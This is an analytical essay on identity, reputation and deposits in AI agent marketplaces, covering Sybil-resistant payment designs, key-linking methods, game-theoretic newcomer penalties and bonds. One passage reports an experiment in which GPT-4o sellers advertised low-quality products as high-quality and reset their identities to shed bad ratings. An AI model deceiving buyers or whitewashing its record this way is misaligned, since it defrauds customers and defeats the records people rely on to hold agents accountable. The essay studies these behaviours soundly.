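A program on a blockchain reserves the capacity along the path when the buyer pays. If the buyer later reports good service, the program releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. If the buyer gives a neutral report or none, the program only releases the capacity. If the buyer reports bad service, it permanently destroys the reserved capacity. New sellers can buy a first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to its capacity, so someone buying first links for a hundred new identities must pay a fee for each one.

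Zhang and his co-authors tested the limit by attaching up to 10,000 fake identities to a graph built from Ethereum payments. Under rules that simply added up positive reports, 10,000 fakes could put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk stayed the same. But this safety meant lost business. The graph was sparse, with 1,055 agents, and 44% of the sampled payments were impossible because no combination of paths could carry them. Even at its loosest settings, AgentValve admitted only half. On a denser artificial network, it admitted nearly all of them.

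Suppose that A and B pay for machine 7 through AgentValve. One client may register several agents, each with its own trust record. A pays K1, B pays K2, and the program approves both payments because there is enough capacity for each. On Friday B reports the failure, and the links that carried B's payment lose capacity. B's loss was capped, but K1 keeps all its trust and nothing connects it to K2. The result is even worse with an exclusivity promise, because B gets the service, doesn't know about A, and reports that all went well, so the capacity from B to K2 grows. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. Their limit applies to the amount at risk at one moment, so buyers who don't notice fraud in time can lose money repeatedly.

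*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses flow to rate sellers rather than to approve payments. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues collected records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents made over 157 days through x402, a web payment system. To rate a seller that a buyer has never used, Anduin looks for other buyers who have paid both that seller and one the buyer already uses. These payments form paths from the buyer to the new seller, and the smallest payment on each path limits how much that path can add to the rating.

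Suppose our buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. A second buyer has paid $8 to the familiar seller and $8 to a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. The plain maximum flow is $4, because all the flow has to pass through our buyer's $4. This limit makes many sellers tie, so Ramji and his co-authors add two looser versions. One counts each of the other buyers separately and gives $4 + $1 = $5. The other multiplies our buyer's $4 by the number of other buyers on the path and lets them share the total, which gives $8.

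In all three versions, a cheat who spends d dollars at honest sellers provably cannot raise its own rating above d, however many fake buyers it creates. Payments from fake buyers to the cheat's own shop cost only the fees, because the money stays with the cheat. But to get onto a path, the fake buyers must also pay a seller that the real buyer already uses, and the cheat doesn't get that money back.

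In tests on 813 buyers, the last version's top-ranked seller was the one the buyer chose next 22.8% of the time. Simply counting shared customers did about as well, at 23.2%, but a cheat could capture first place with all 813 buyers for $358. Under Anduin, this cost $8,259, about 20% of everything those buyers had spent. Individual buyers cost less to capture, with the biggest costing $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

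The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the cheat's shop, since such a payment would reflect real service. But the seller of machine 7 provides real service most of the time. K1 and K2 can both have satisfied customers and well-earned ratings, and the theorem does not limit those ratings. Ramji and colleagues also treat a wallet shared by several agents as a source of noise, and suggest giving each agent its own key to keep their histories separate. That would improve the ratings, but it would also remove a link between keys that a reader of the log could have used.

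### Guessing from money, timing and style

Statistical linking tries to estimate the missing owner function o(k) from traces that keys leave. For example, Xiong and colleagues traced the wallets of ERC-8004's reviewers to find those with a common source of funds. Because unrelated customers can share a funder, they describe the resulting groups only as "candidate" campaigns.

Timing can reveal a shared owner when the operator is careless. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments on Moltbook, the social network for agents. On 877 posts, at least two of the four commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds. Almost all of their comments appeared on a single day. Four independent owners are unlikely to have done this by chance.

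The writing suggested the opposite. Li measured the comments' similarity and found that each account's comments varied more than a typical account's. Comments from different accounts in the group differed about as much as comments from the same account. Either one operator using varied prompts or several operators working together would explain this. Coordination is easier to show than common ownership, but two incompatible promises count as equivocation only if the same owner made both.

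*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for Moltbook accounts run by the same operator by checking for repeated text, posts within the same ten-minute windows, numbered names and accounts that replied to themselves. It counted 160 pairs of agents with closely matching activity and 301 groups with similar names. It describes 2,411 posts of an identical line of code, made under 136 names, as the largest coordinated operation. But the line was a command for creating units of a cryptocurrency called CLAW. Anyone who wanted some would presumably have to post the same command, so the match alone is weak evidence that the 136 names had one owner.

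Unrelated agents also resemble each other because they run on the same software. Many agents on Moltbook used a framework called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so two strangers' agents may run on the same schedule. Li also found that agents did not develop the consistent topics or style that human users usually do. If two sellers both use Claude with similar instructions, their messages will look alike, and a test of writing style may attribute them to one owner when they only share a model.

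*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method that can link people's pseudonymous accounts to their real identities or to each other. It uses language models to summarise what an account has revealed, search for possible matches and rank them. Each additional detail a person posts makes a match more likely. An agent's messages contain fewer personal details, but a seller's agents might still reveal the same stock, prices or delivery times under two names. It is not yet known whether the method would work on commercial agents.

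### How strong is a probable link?

Suppose a method flags 99% of pairs of keys with the same owner and only 0.1% of pairs with different owners. (These figures are invented, and generous.) By Bayes' rule,

odds of one owner after a flag = odds before × (0.99 / 0.001).

Suppose a log has 10,000 keys and K1 has exactly one twin. Before any test, the odds that a given other key is the twin are 1 to 9,998. If the method flags that key, the probability is still only about 9%, because the method also flags around ten innocent keys. But suppose K1 and K2 have both promised machine 7 for Friday afternoon. A reseller or an impostor could still explain this, but there are fewer innocent explanations than for a random pair of keys. If the odds before the test are 1 to 4, a flag raises the probability that K2 is the twin to 99.6%.

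Linking keys therefore helps most where the log already contains a warning, and least with a promise such as "we supply nobody else in your industry", which thousands of unrelated sellers may have signed. Even the 99.6% figure is too high if the innocent explanations also cause false matches. Two resellers of time at the same data centre may well use the same model, booking software and payment service, so they would match far more often than 0.1% of the time.

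Two signatures under one key are much better evidence than a statistical link between two keys, because checking them takes no data about other sellers and no choice of threshold. A rival needs the seller's private key to fake the signatures, but may be able to fake a statistical link just by opening a new account and copying the seller's habits. It would therefore be reckless to penalize a statistical match automatically, even if doing so is reasonable for a double signature.

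### Could a weak link still deter?

Linking raises the chance of exposing a seller with two keys above zero. If cheating B brings in an extra $100 and K1's reputation is worth $5,000, a chance of exposure just above 2% would be enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. Linking can therefore be useful without being reliable, provided that the seller can't easily avoid it.

Honest sellers also face false matches, and destroying a $5,000 reputation on weak evidence would drive them away, so milder responses make more sense. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating wallets with a common source of funds as one reviewer and capping their combined influence on a score. An honest reviewer matched by mistake then loses some influence but keeps its name. For promises, B could respond to a match by asking for the data centre's booking record before paying. However, a smaller penalty needs a higher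 chance of exposure to deter a seller. If the seller expects to lose only the sale to B, a 2% chance of exposure will not stop it from trying.

Sellers can also learn to leave fewer traces. On Moltbook, the 12-second gap disappeared after the burst of comments, when the four accounts began commenting in near-simultaneous batches and then stopped commenting. A seller with two keys has an easier job than the operator of those accounts, who left more than 100,000 comments to analyse. The seller only has to keep two sources of funds and two sets of habits apart, and K2 may never sign anything except the promise to B.

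## What happens when a promise-breaker can return under a new name?

Buyers can't tell whether K3 belongs to the seller they caught under K1, but they can offer every new key worse terms than an established one, so that a cheat loses something by starting again. This newcomer penalty deters whitewashing, but it also applies to honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement does much better as long as names are free.

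On the early web, a woman who had invented an illness and an abusive boyfriend for an online support group moved on to other groups each time members found her out. Members of another early group, for parents of premature babies, discovered that a girl had been deceiving them for months. They began checking that people were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

### A game with replaceable names

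In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large number of players meet in random pairs, once per period. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better still by cheating, or "defecting". A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player defects** | 2 | 0 |

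For machine 7, a seller cooperates by keeping the slot free for the buyer and defects by taking the money and selling the slot again. A buyer can defect by not paying. Two cooperators earn 2 between them, while a defector and a cooperator earn 1 between them, so each defection lowers their total by 1. If everyone always cooperates, the average payoff is 1 per period.

After each period, a fraction a of the players leave for good, and the same number of newcomers replace them. Players don't know in advance when they will leave. A public record shows what every name did in every past period, but a player can take a new name at any time for free, and nobody can tell a returning player from a real newcomer. This record is more complete than any log of promises because it includes every defection, even those a real victim might never notice.

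### Punishing only the offender

If players can't change their names, a mild rule is enough to keep them honest. Everyone cooperates, except with a player who broke the rule in the previous period. Defecting gains a player 1, whatever the partner does. In the next period the new partner defects in return, which costs the player 2. The player is still in the game by then with probability 1 − a, so cheating does not pay as long as

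2(1 − a) ≥ 1,

which is true if no more than half the players leave each period. Everyone cooperates with newcomers, and nothing is lost.

This rule fails when players can change names freely. A player can defect, take a new name and meet a partner who cooperates with newcomers. A player who does this every period avoids punishment and earns 2 each time instead of 1. Blacklisting K1 in a log of promises has the same weakness.

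Friedman and Resnick also consider a rule that doesn't depend on names, under which everyone defects forever as soon as anyone defects. In theory this produces full cooperation, because a single defection would hurt the defector along with everyone else. But people press the wrong key or lose their connection, and a few enjoy causing trouble. Even if mistakes are rare, someone eventually makes one and cooperation ends for good. Limiting the punishment to a few periods helps only in small groups. If 10,000 players each make one mistake in a thousand moves, there are about ten mistakes per period, so the punishment would never stop.

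### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick call the rule that still works when players make mistakes "paying your dues". An entrant is a name with no record, and a veteran is a name that has followed the rule so far. Two entrants cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans. Entrants also cooperate with veterans, but veterans defect against entrants in periods that a public random signal picks with probability q. (Here q measures how harsh the newcomer penalty is; earlier it was the chance of exposure.) Everyone defects against a name that has broken the rule, so its owner does better to start again as an entrant.

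To find how harsh the penalty has to be, take a very large population and ignore mistakes. A fraction a of the players are then entrants. An entrant who meets a veteran gets −1 instead of 1 with probability q, and a veteran who meets an entrant gets 2 instead of 1 with the same probability. On average, therefore,

entrant's payoff = 1 − 2q(1 − a)

veteran's payoff = 1 + aq.

The veteran earns q(2 − a) more. A veteran who cheats and returns under a new name loses this amount for one period, after which the new name is a veteran too. The loss matters only if the player is still in the game, which has probability 1 − a. Since cheating gains 1, it stops being profitable when

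(1 − a)q(2 − a) = 1, so q = 1/((1 − a)(2 − a)).

The cost to the whole population follows from counting defections. A randomly chosen player is a veteran with probability 1 − a, meets an entrant with probability a and then defects with probability q. Each defection destroys one unit, so

average loss = a(1 − a)q = a/(2 − a).

| Players leaving each period (a) | Chance that a veteran defects against an entrant (q) | Average loss |
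|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 0.51 | 0.5% |
| **5%** | 0.54 | 2.6% |
| **10%** | 0.58 | 5.3% |
| **20%** | 0.69 | 11.1% |
| **30%** | 0.84 | 17.6% |

At 10% turnover the average loss is only about 5%, but it is spread very unevenly. An entrant earns roughly nothing in its first period, and can expect to later recover about half of that loss by mistreating newcomers itself. If more than about 38% of players leave each period, the required probability of mistreatment, q, would exceed 1, so even mistreating every newcomer for one period would not deter cheating.

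The penalty also has to grow with the gain from cheating. If a player could gain g by cheating instead of 1, q would have to be g times as large. At 10% turnover, q reaches its maximum of 1 when g is 1.71. To deter a seller who can sell one very valuable slot twice, buyers would need to make the penalty last longer than one period or make it harsher in each period.

### Is there a kinder rule?

Veterans could try to spare honest newcomers, for example by mistreating newcomers only after a period in which somebody cheated. This helps in a small group, but in a large one somebody makes a mistake in nearly every period, so veterans nearly always mistreat newcomers.

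Friedman and Resnick's theorem rules out any large improvement. When the turnover rate, a, is below 30%, consider any average payoff even slightly above 1 − a/(2 − a). No equilibrium reaches that payoff if mistakes are rare enough but the population is so large that some still happen regularly. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone.) The theorem assumes that players occasionally lose their names by accident, so the number of new names varies by chance and players can't detect a whitewasher by counting them.

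The proof combines two ideas. First, when many players are already making mistakes, one more defection hardly changes how the population treats newcomers, so a rule that responds to the total amount of cheating gives most players little reason to cooperate. Only a gap between the payoffs of veterans and entrants can deter them from defecting. Second, letting veterans take from entrants creates that gap with the smallest loss in total payoff, because the veteran gains part of what the entrant loses, whereas two entrants who defect against each other both lose.

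In this model, having new sellers charge less is more efficient than a slow start in which they can make only small deals. The discount goes to the buyer, whereas nobody benefits when a slow start prevents a large deal. But a slow start limits how much a buyer can lose to a cheat who isn't deterred, which the model leaves out.

The theorem applies when players can't choose their partners, everyone has the same amount to gain, all cheating is recorded and each player uses one name at a time. Friedman and Resnick propose ending free, unlimited names, either by charging an entry fee or by issuing each person one pseudonym per setting.

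### Strangers in file-sharing networks

File-sharing networks had a very similar problem. Everyone wanted to download, but uploading used bandwidth, and a user with a bad record could rejoin under a new name. Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated 100 users over 1,000 rounds in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. In each round, every user requested one file and could provide one. A user gained 7 from receiving a file and lost 1 from providing one, so full cooperation gave everyone 6 per round. A third of the users began by always sharing and a third by never sharing. The rest decided whether to help another user by comparing how much that user had given and taken. Users gradually switched to strategies that seemed to earn more. Those who never shared took a new name after every transaction.

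Cooperation failed completely when the users who checked records helped every stranger. It survived when they refused every stranger, but only if all users could see one another's records and some started out willing to share unconditionally. When users had only their own experience to go on, two honest strangers each waited for the other to help first. Unconditional sharers were needed even with shared records because someone has to take the first risk on a new name.

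Feldman and colleagues' solution was to have users treat each stranger according to how recent strangers had behaved. If strangers had lately provided half as many files as they took, a user would help the next one with probability one half. With shared records, this worked as well as refusing all strangers until turnover reached about 10% per round. When users had only their own records, it worked much better than refusing all strangers.

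The simulation results are compatible with Friedman and Resnick's theorem, although the rule looks like the kinder one they ruled out. Their theorem concerns whether any player could gain by cheating, and a lone whitewasher among trusting users still could. The simulated users learned from strategies they had seen succeed and never tried one at random, so whitewashing may not have come back once it died out. People who run AI agents for profit would probably rediscover it.

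Feldman and Chuang studied this problem mathematically in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005). The well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers and then copies whatever the partner did last. It is very hard to beat when names are permanent, but it loses easily to a whitewasher, who cheats each partner and comes back as a stranger. Whitewashers still do better when players cooperate with strangers only some of the time, at any probability above zero. Players who share records can defeat whitewashers, but only if they cooperate with strangers less than half the time, and sometimes even that is not enough.

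Friedman and Resnick's veterans also cooperate with newcomers less than half the time, because q is always above one half. The two models agree partly by coincidence, since q depends on the payoffs Friedman and Resnick chose. Still, a little extra caution towards strangers is not enough in either model.

The overall harm from penalising newcomers depends on how many strangers there are. In *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) found that penalising all newcomers seriously harms performance only when turnover is high, which fits the formula a/(2 − a).

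### What a new name costs on eBay

On eBay, buyers impose the newcomer penalty themselves by bidding less. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues measured this penalty in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) with the help of John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards. Swanson prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under a new name, assigned at random. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

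An 8.1% discount on sales under a new key would deter the seller of machine 7 from selling a slot twice only if the discount lasted for at least thirteen sales and the seller expected to make that many more. Suppose a slot sells for $100, so a seller with a new key gets $8.10 less. Selling the slot twice brings in an extra $100 at almost no cost. If the seller then had to start again under a new key, it would take thirteen discounted sales to wipe out that gain.

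In a second experiment, buyers offered relatively new sellers with one or two negative ratings as much as they offered those with none. This makes some sense if buyers are already suspicious of new names. It means that a new seller gains little by changing names after a complaint, but also that the seller could cheat once or twice without losing much.

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers over time and found that, after a first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived faster but did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

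An earlier working paper, also called *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, suggests that some departing sellers may return under a new identity. This is hard to confirm, because a returning seller looks like any other new seller. The complaints before departure could come from sellers who cheat because they no longer need their names, or from sellers whose businesses are failing and who ship late before giving up.

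### AI sellers with a reset option

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, gave AI sellers an explicit option to whitewash, which meant refreshing their reputation and re-entering the market. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded for ten simulated rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality product cost $2 to make and sold for $3, but a seller could advertise it as high-quality and charge $8. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and then rated the seller. Sellers could whitewash only from a certain round onwards.

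Across five runs, sellers returned under new names an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, although nobody had told them to. About a quarter of the units they listed were low-quality products advertised as high-quality, so some sellers presumably had bad ratings to escape.

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers during the simulation, and 63% of the answers favoured resetting a damaged identity. This is weaker evidence than the actual resets, because the researchers told every seller, including any honest ones, that it had many bad reviews because of past fraud and that a reset would clear them. The answers show that the model understood whitewashing and was often willing to do it, but not that it would have thought of the idea unprompted.

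The sellers gained nothing by resetting their names. The buyers had enough money to buy every product, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings. The instructions also allowed only one action per round, so a seller who reset its name apparently gave up a round of sales. The sellers may have reset anyway because they inferred from their instructions that higher ratings could attract more buyers. Buyers imposed no newcomer penalty, so we can't tell from the simulation whether one would have stopped the resets. The next experiment could make buyers choosy and vary how much less they pay new names.

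When Lei and colleagues asked the sellers to imagine that they were in the last round and about to lose their reputation, every answer favoured selling low quality. Newcomer penalties depend on the seller having a future in the market. Friedman and Resnick's players always have some chance of one, but many AI agents exist only for a single job.

### New keys in a log of promises

Any buyer who reads a log can impose a newcomer penalty. B could offer K3 a lower price, or insist on paying only after using the machine. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar custom among online traders of Magic cards, where a trader without a reputation had to send a card first. Paying afterwards works better than a discount for a double-sold slot, because if B finds machine 7 busy on Friday, B keeps its money and the seller gains nothing from the second promise. However, an honest new seller then has to trust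 B to pay. Paying afterwards would not help with a promise of exclusivity, because B would not notice the breach.

Many honest agents would also have new keys, and they would face the same terms. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a is the rate at which people come and go, but in a log that identifies parties by key, it is the rate at which keys come and go. An old company that gives each of forty copies of its agent a separate key has to accept a newcomer's terms forty times. A sub-agent whose key signs only one promise is always a newcomer. A principal that follows the W3C's advice to use a different name with every counterparty is a newcomer to each of them, however long it has been in business.

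Almost everyone in a young market is new. The ERC-8004 registry had been open for only about fifteen weeks when Xiong and colleagues counted its registrations, so none of the registered names could have had a long record there.

Short-lived keys also make the penalty less effective. The penalty deters cheating because honest sellers eventually escape it and whitewashers don't. A principal that uses a new key for every job faces the penalty every time, whether or not it cheats, so it has nothing extra to lose by cheating. Fixing this would require tying the record to something that outlasts the keys, such as the handles in *The Agent Record*, and honest companies would have to give up some privacy.

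### Names kept in reserve

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players use one name at a time, but a real seller can prepare several. The seller of machine 7 could create a dozen keys today, serve real customers honestly under all of them, and have a dozen established names by next year. Whether this defeats the newcomer penalty depends on whether the victims notice they were cheated.

Suppose establishing a name costs a seller D, and breaking one promise gains the seller g. The seller promises Friday's slot to A under K1 and to B under K2, both established names. B finds the machine busy and complains, which makes K2 worthless. Replacing K2 costs D, so the seller loses by promising the slot twice if D is greater than g. The newcomer penalty can therefore deter a seller with two names even if nobody ever connects them.

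Now suppose the seller promises A and B, under the same two keys, that it supplies nobody else in their industry. Neither buyer sees a broken promise, so both names keep clean records and the seller can use them again. The seller pays D once but gains g every time. If establishing K2 costs $1,000 and the false promise brings in $200 a quarter, the seller recovers that cost after five quarters and profits from then on. Buyers could delay that point by raising D, but this would make entry more expensive for every honest newcomer.

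A cheat may also be able to establish a name for less than D. In the model, players meet at random, so an entrant in a large population almost always pays its dues to a stranger. In a market where agents choose their partners, the seller can use K2 to trade with K1 and pay the dues to itself. Under K2, it could promise K1 something trivial and keep the promise, and the log would record another kept promise. On eBay, according to the working paper on seller reputation, sellers could build up good feedback by buying instead of selling. Buyers can partly protect themselves by counting only dealings with parties they already trust, as Anduin does.

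Feldman and colleagues' file-sharing simulations also included "traitors", who build up a good reputation and then exploit it. When records never expired, cooperation lasted until one user turned traitor after 600 rounds. Other users saw that this benefited the traitor and copied it, and cooperation eventually collapsed. Cooperation stayed high when users gave more weight to recent behaviour, because they soon noticed that a traitor had changed. The same approach would make reserve names harder to maintain in a log, since the seller would have to continue trading under each one to keep its record fresh.

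## Can fees or deposits do the work of identity?

The seller of machine 7 can use a second key because keys cost almost nothing. A marketplace could change that by charging for every key, or by demanding a deposit that the seller loses if it breaks a promise. Nobody would then have to find out who owns K2. A well-designed deposit works however many keys the seller has if the buyer can see whether the seller delivered, as with Friday's slot, but it mostly fails for promises that a seller can break in secret.

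### Charging for a name

Friedman and Resnick showed that when names are free, honest newcomers have to accept bad treatment. They also considered charging an entry fee for each name. A cheat who wants to start again then has to pay again, so veterans can risk treating newcomers well. Charging a fee also wastes less than making registration slow, because somebody receives the money, whereas the time is lost.

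In one version, the players of the previous period share the fees that newcomers pay. If everyone uses the same number of names on average, players get their fees back over time, and only those who keep changing names lose. But some players would stay just to collect the payments, and players who expect to leave soon would never recover their fee. Giving the money to charity removes that reason to stay, but it makes the fee a real cost, which some people mind much more than others.

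Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with rich and poor players. A tenth of the players leave each period, so the average player stays for ten periods and earns 10 in total if everyone cooperates. Poor players value a unit of money at 1, and wealthy players value it at only 0.01. Cheating once gains 1, and the cheat needs a new name only if it is still in the game, which has probability 0.9. A fee therefore deters a wealthy player only if

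0.9 × 0.01 × fee ≥ 1, so fee ≥ 111.

But no poor player would pay more than 10 to join. With a fee of 5, poor players would join and stay honest, while wealthy players would feel it as 0.05 and cheat every period. A large cloud company and a one-person business selling computing time differ in much the same way.

In 2008 the computer scientists Boris Margolin and Brian Levine proposed a cost-benefit test for Sybil attacks. They divide the value of the attacker's goal by the cost of one identity, and the attack is profitable only if the result exceeds a critical value, which depends on the application. If an attack takes 1,000 fake identities, a $1 fee protects anything worth less than $1,000. A small fee can therefore protect a system that an attacker has to flood with identities. But a seller needs only one extra key to make a double promise, so the critical value is about 1. To protect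 a $100 slot, every key would have to cost $100. Today's blockchain fees are far too low to discourage registration, since Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October 2026.

Margolin and Levine favoured a recurring fee, which suits promises of exclusivity better than a single payment does. If a false promise under K2 brings in $200 a quarter, the seller eventually recovers any one-off fee, but a fee of more than $200 a quarter keeps K2 unprofitable. The same fee would cost an honest company more than $8,000 a quarter if it gave each of forty copies of its agent a separate key.

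A small fee may hardly reduce the number of fake names. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, describe a reward of 10 that participants share in proportion to how many identities they have. Suppose other people have three identities and each identity costs 0.1. A participant with one identity gets a quarter of the reward and nets 2.4, while one with two gets two fifths and nets 3.8. Continuing the calculation shows that the most profitable number is 14, which nets about 6.8. The fee would have to reach 1.5 to remove the gain from a second identity, and an honest participant would then keep only 1 of its 2.5 share.

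### How large does a deposit have to be?

An entry fee takes money from everyone, but an honest seller gets a deposit, or bond, back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) work out how large the deposit must be when a cheat can return under a new name. In their model, an agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). Both attract business, and the more business an agent has, the more it can steal.

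An honest agent earns a fee on its business, while a cheat takes a larger share of the money passing through its hands, loses its deposit and has to start again. Cheating pays more than honesty in a single period if

[θ − f − κₛ(1 − a)]v − κᵣ > 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| **v** | Business that customers entrust to the agent in one period | 1 |
| **θ** | Share of that business a cheat can take | 0.5 |
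| **f** | Share an honest agent earns as its fee | 0.05 |
| **κₛ** | Deposit, or stake, as a share of v | 0 at first |
| **a** | Cost of keeping one unit of money locked up for the period | 0.02 |
| **κᵣ** | Cost of starting again after cheating | 0.1 |

The factor (1 − a) appears because a cheat loses the whole deposit, while an honest agent bears only the cost of locking it up. With the example values and no deposit, cheating pays 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 more than honesty. A deposit of 0.35/0.98, or about 0.36, removes this gain. If one unit is $1,000, an agent handling $1,000 of business would have to deposit about $360. The condition leaves out the cost of doing good work, so the deposit must be larger when promises are expensive to keep.

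Now suppose the same agent has a weaker reputation and handles only 0.2 units of business. Without a deposit, it would gain 0.09 by cheating and lose 0.1, so it stays honest and becomes a risk only when its reputation is better.

A better reputation also gives the agent more future business to lose. Let β be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. Gatta and colleagues study a limiting case in which reputations barely change from one period to the next, and find that, without a deposit, more business increases the temptation to cheat if

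θ > f/(1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of all present and future fees on one unit of business. In the example, a growing reputation makes an agent more reliable if its β is above 0.9 and more dangerous if its β is below that. At β = 0.95 the fees are worth 1 to the agent, twice what it could steal, while at β = 0.8 they are worth only 0.25. An AI agent that its owner plans to shut down after the current job would have a very low β, unless the owner cares about the name's reputation.

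A patient agent with a lot of business pays to keep a large deposit locked up in every period, whereas a cheat loses the deposit once and then needs only a small one under its new name. If a is greater than 1 − β, a larger deposit can therefore make cheating relatively more attractive to the busiest agents, who start with the strongest reasons to stay honest. But Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the same limiting case, a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a is below f.

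Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically, on a grid of 300 reputation levels by 300 maturities. Here a cheating agent could take 70% of the business, an honest agent earned 6%, and starting again cost 0.05. Larger deposits and greater patience generally reduced the share of reputations at which cheating was the best choice. In one set of runs with β = 0.9 and slowly changing reputations, raising the deposit in steps from 0 to 0.3 eliminated cheating. The one-period condition would have required a deposit of about 0.61, so concern for future business made at least half of that deposit unnecessary.

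Larger deposits can also make honest agents put in less effort. A deposit makes each unit of future business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to earn a better reputation through good service. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

The model assumes that an agent that cheats always loses its deposit. If it loses the deposit only with probability p, then pκₛ replaces κₛ in the condition, and the deposit in the example has to be about 0.36/p. When p is one half, that is about 0.71, more than the agent could steal. If losing the deposit depends on the log's test, using a second key reduces p to zero. Gatta and colleagues model one identity at a time and leave the use of several at once as an extension.

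### A deposit tied to one key

Deposits that are forfeited on proof of a contradiction are attractive because nobody has to judge the case. Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (2015), designed one for Bitcoin, partly because equivocators may be pseudonymous and hard to punish in other ways. For machine 7, it would work as follows.

1. The seller locks up money under K1 until some time after Friday. Until then, the money can move only with signatures from both the seller and a named beneficiary.
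2. With each promise, the seller sends a piece of data that ties a statement ("reserved for A") to a context ("machine 7, Friday, noon to six").
3. If the seller makes two different statements in the same context, anyone who has both can calculate K1's private key.
4. The beneficiary uses that private key, along with its own, to take the deposit.

The third step depends on simple algebra. Each statement becomes a number x, and the seller has to supply a second number r such that x + mr has the same value for every statement in that context, where m is the private key. Two statements then give

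m = (x₀ − x₁)/(r₁ − r₀),

with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. A single statement does not reveal m, much as a single point does not determine the slope of a line. On an ordinary laptop, the seller needed about 9 milliseconds to produce the data for a statement, and a buyer needed about 4 to check it.

Proof-of-stake blockchains apply a similar principle when they "slash" the deposits of participants whose keys sign conflicting blocks. In the protocols that *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) describes, anyone can prove this offence by comparing the signatures on the two blocks.

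In both cases, the evidence concerns a single key. If the seller uses K1 for A and K2 for B, neither private key leaks and the seller keeps both deposits.

If the seller could name K3 as the beneficiary, it would pay the penalty to itself, so a buyer should insist on being the beneficiary or choosing one. Another version of the design names no beneficiary, and Bitcoin's miners, who add transactions to its ledger, compete for the money. Ruffing and colleagues calculate that a seller who also mines, with a quarter of the network's computing power, would have a one-in-three chance of winning back its own deposit, so the deposit has to be 1.5 times the intended penalty.

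### Two names, two bonds

Suppose A and B each pay $100 for Friday's slot, which only one of them can use. An honest seller would have earned $100, so the second sale gains the seller another $100 before any penalty. Suppose also that each bond is $150 and that locking up an extra one costs $1.50, roughly what the money would earn in ten weeks at 5% a year. Leaving reputation aside, the seller's net gain from cheating depends on what makes it lose a bond:

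| The seller loses a bond if | Both promises under one name | Each promise under a different name |
|---|---|---|
| **The log proves a contradiction (one bond per name)** | 100 − 150 = −$50 | 100 − 1.50 = $98.50 |
| **A buyer does not get the slot (one bond per promise)** | 100 − 150 − 1.50 = −$51.50 | 100 − 150 − 1.50 = −$51.50 |

A second name turns a $50 loss into a $98.50 profit under the contradiction rule but changes nothing under the delivery rule. B paid for a slot and didn't get it, so B collects on the bond behind that promise whether K2 belongs to the seller, a reseller or an impostor.

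Every promise needs its own bond for this to work. If a single $150 bond covered everything promised under K1, the seller could sell the slot to five buyers, gain an extra $400 and lose $150. The bond also has to exceed what the seller gains by breaking the promise. A $90 bond would leave the seller with a profit of about $9.

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Unlike payment afterwards, this doesn't require an honest new seller to trust the buyer. Xiong and colleagues describe escrow in the Agent Commerce Protocol, which agents use to hire each other. The buyer pays into a shared program on a blockchain, and the program later pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and for whoever evaluates the work. The program typically pays an address different from the wallet in the seller's ERC-8004 registration, so the buyer may be unable to connect the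 name it looked up with the party it paid. That connection matters less with escrow, because the buyer's money is safe either way.

But escrow alone doesn't penalize overbooking. The seller could promise the slot to both A and B, wait to see which customer is more valuable, and lose only the other sale. If the seller must also post a bond, it loses money when it breaks one of the promises, and that money can compensate the customer who planned around the slot and didn't get it.

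Other industries have long used such arrangements. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares them with the performance bonds that insurers issue in construction, which cover the client if the contractor is late or the project fails. It proposes a standard for AI agents that combines escrow, collateral and an underwriter, who takes on part of the risk.

### Who decides whether the seller delivered?

Two signed statements can prove a contradiction, but somebody has to judge whether a seller delivered. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds because a bond requires a central authority to judge this, and people on the internet often distrust central authorities.

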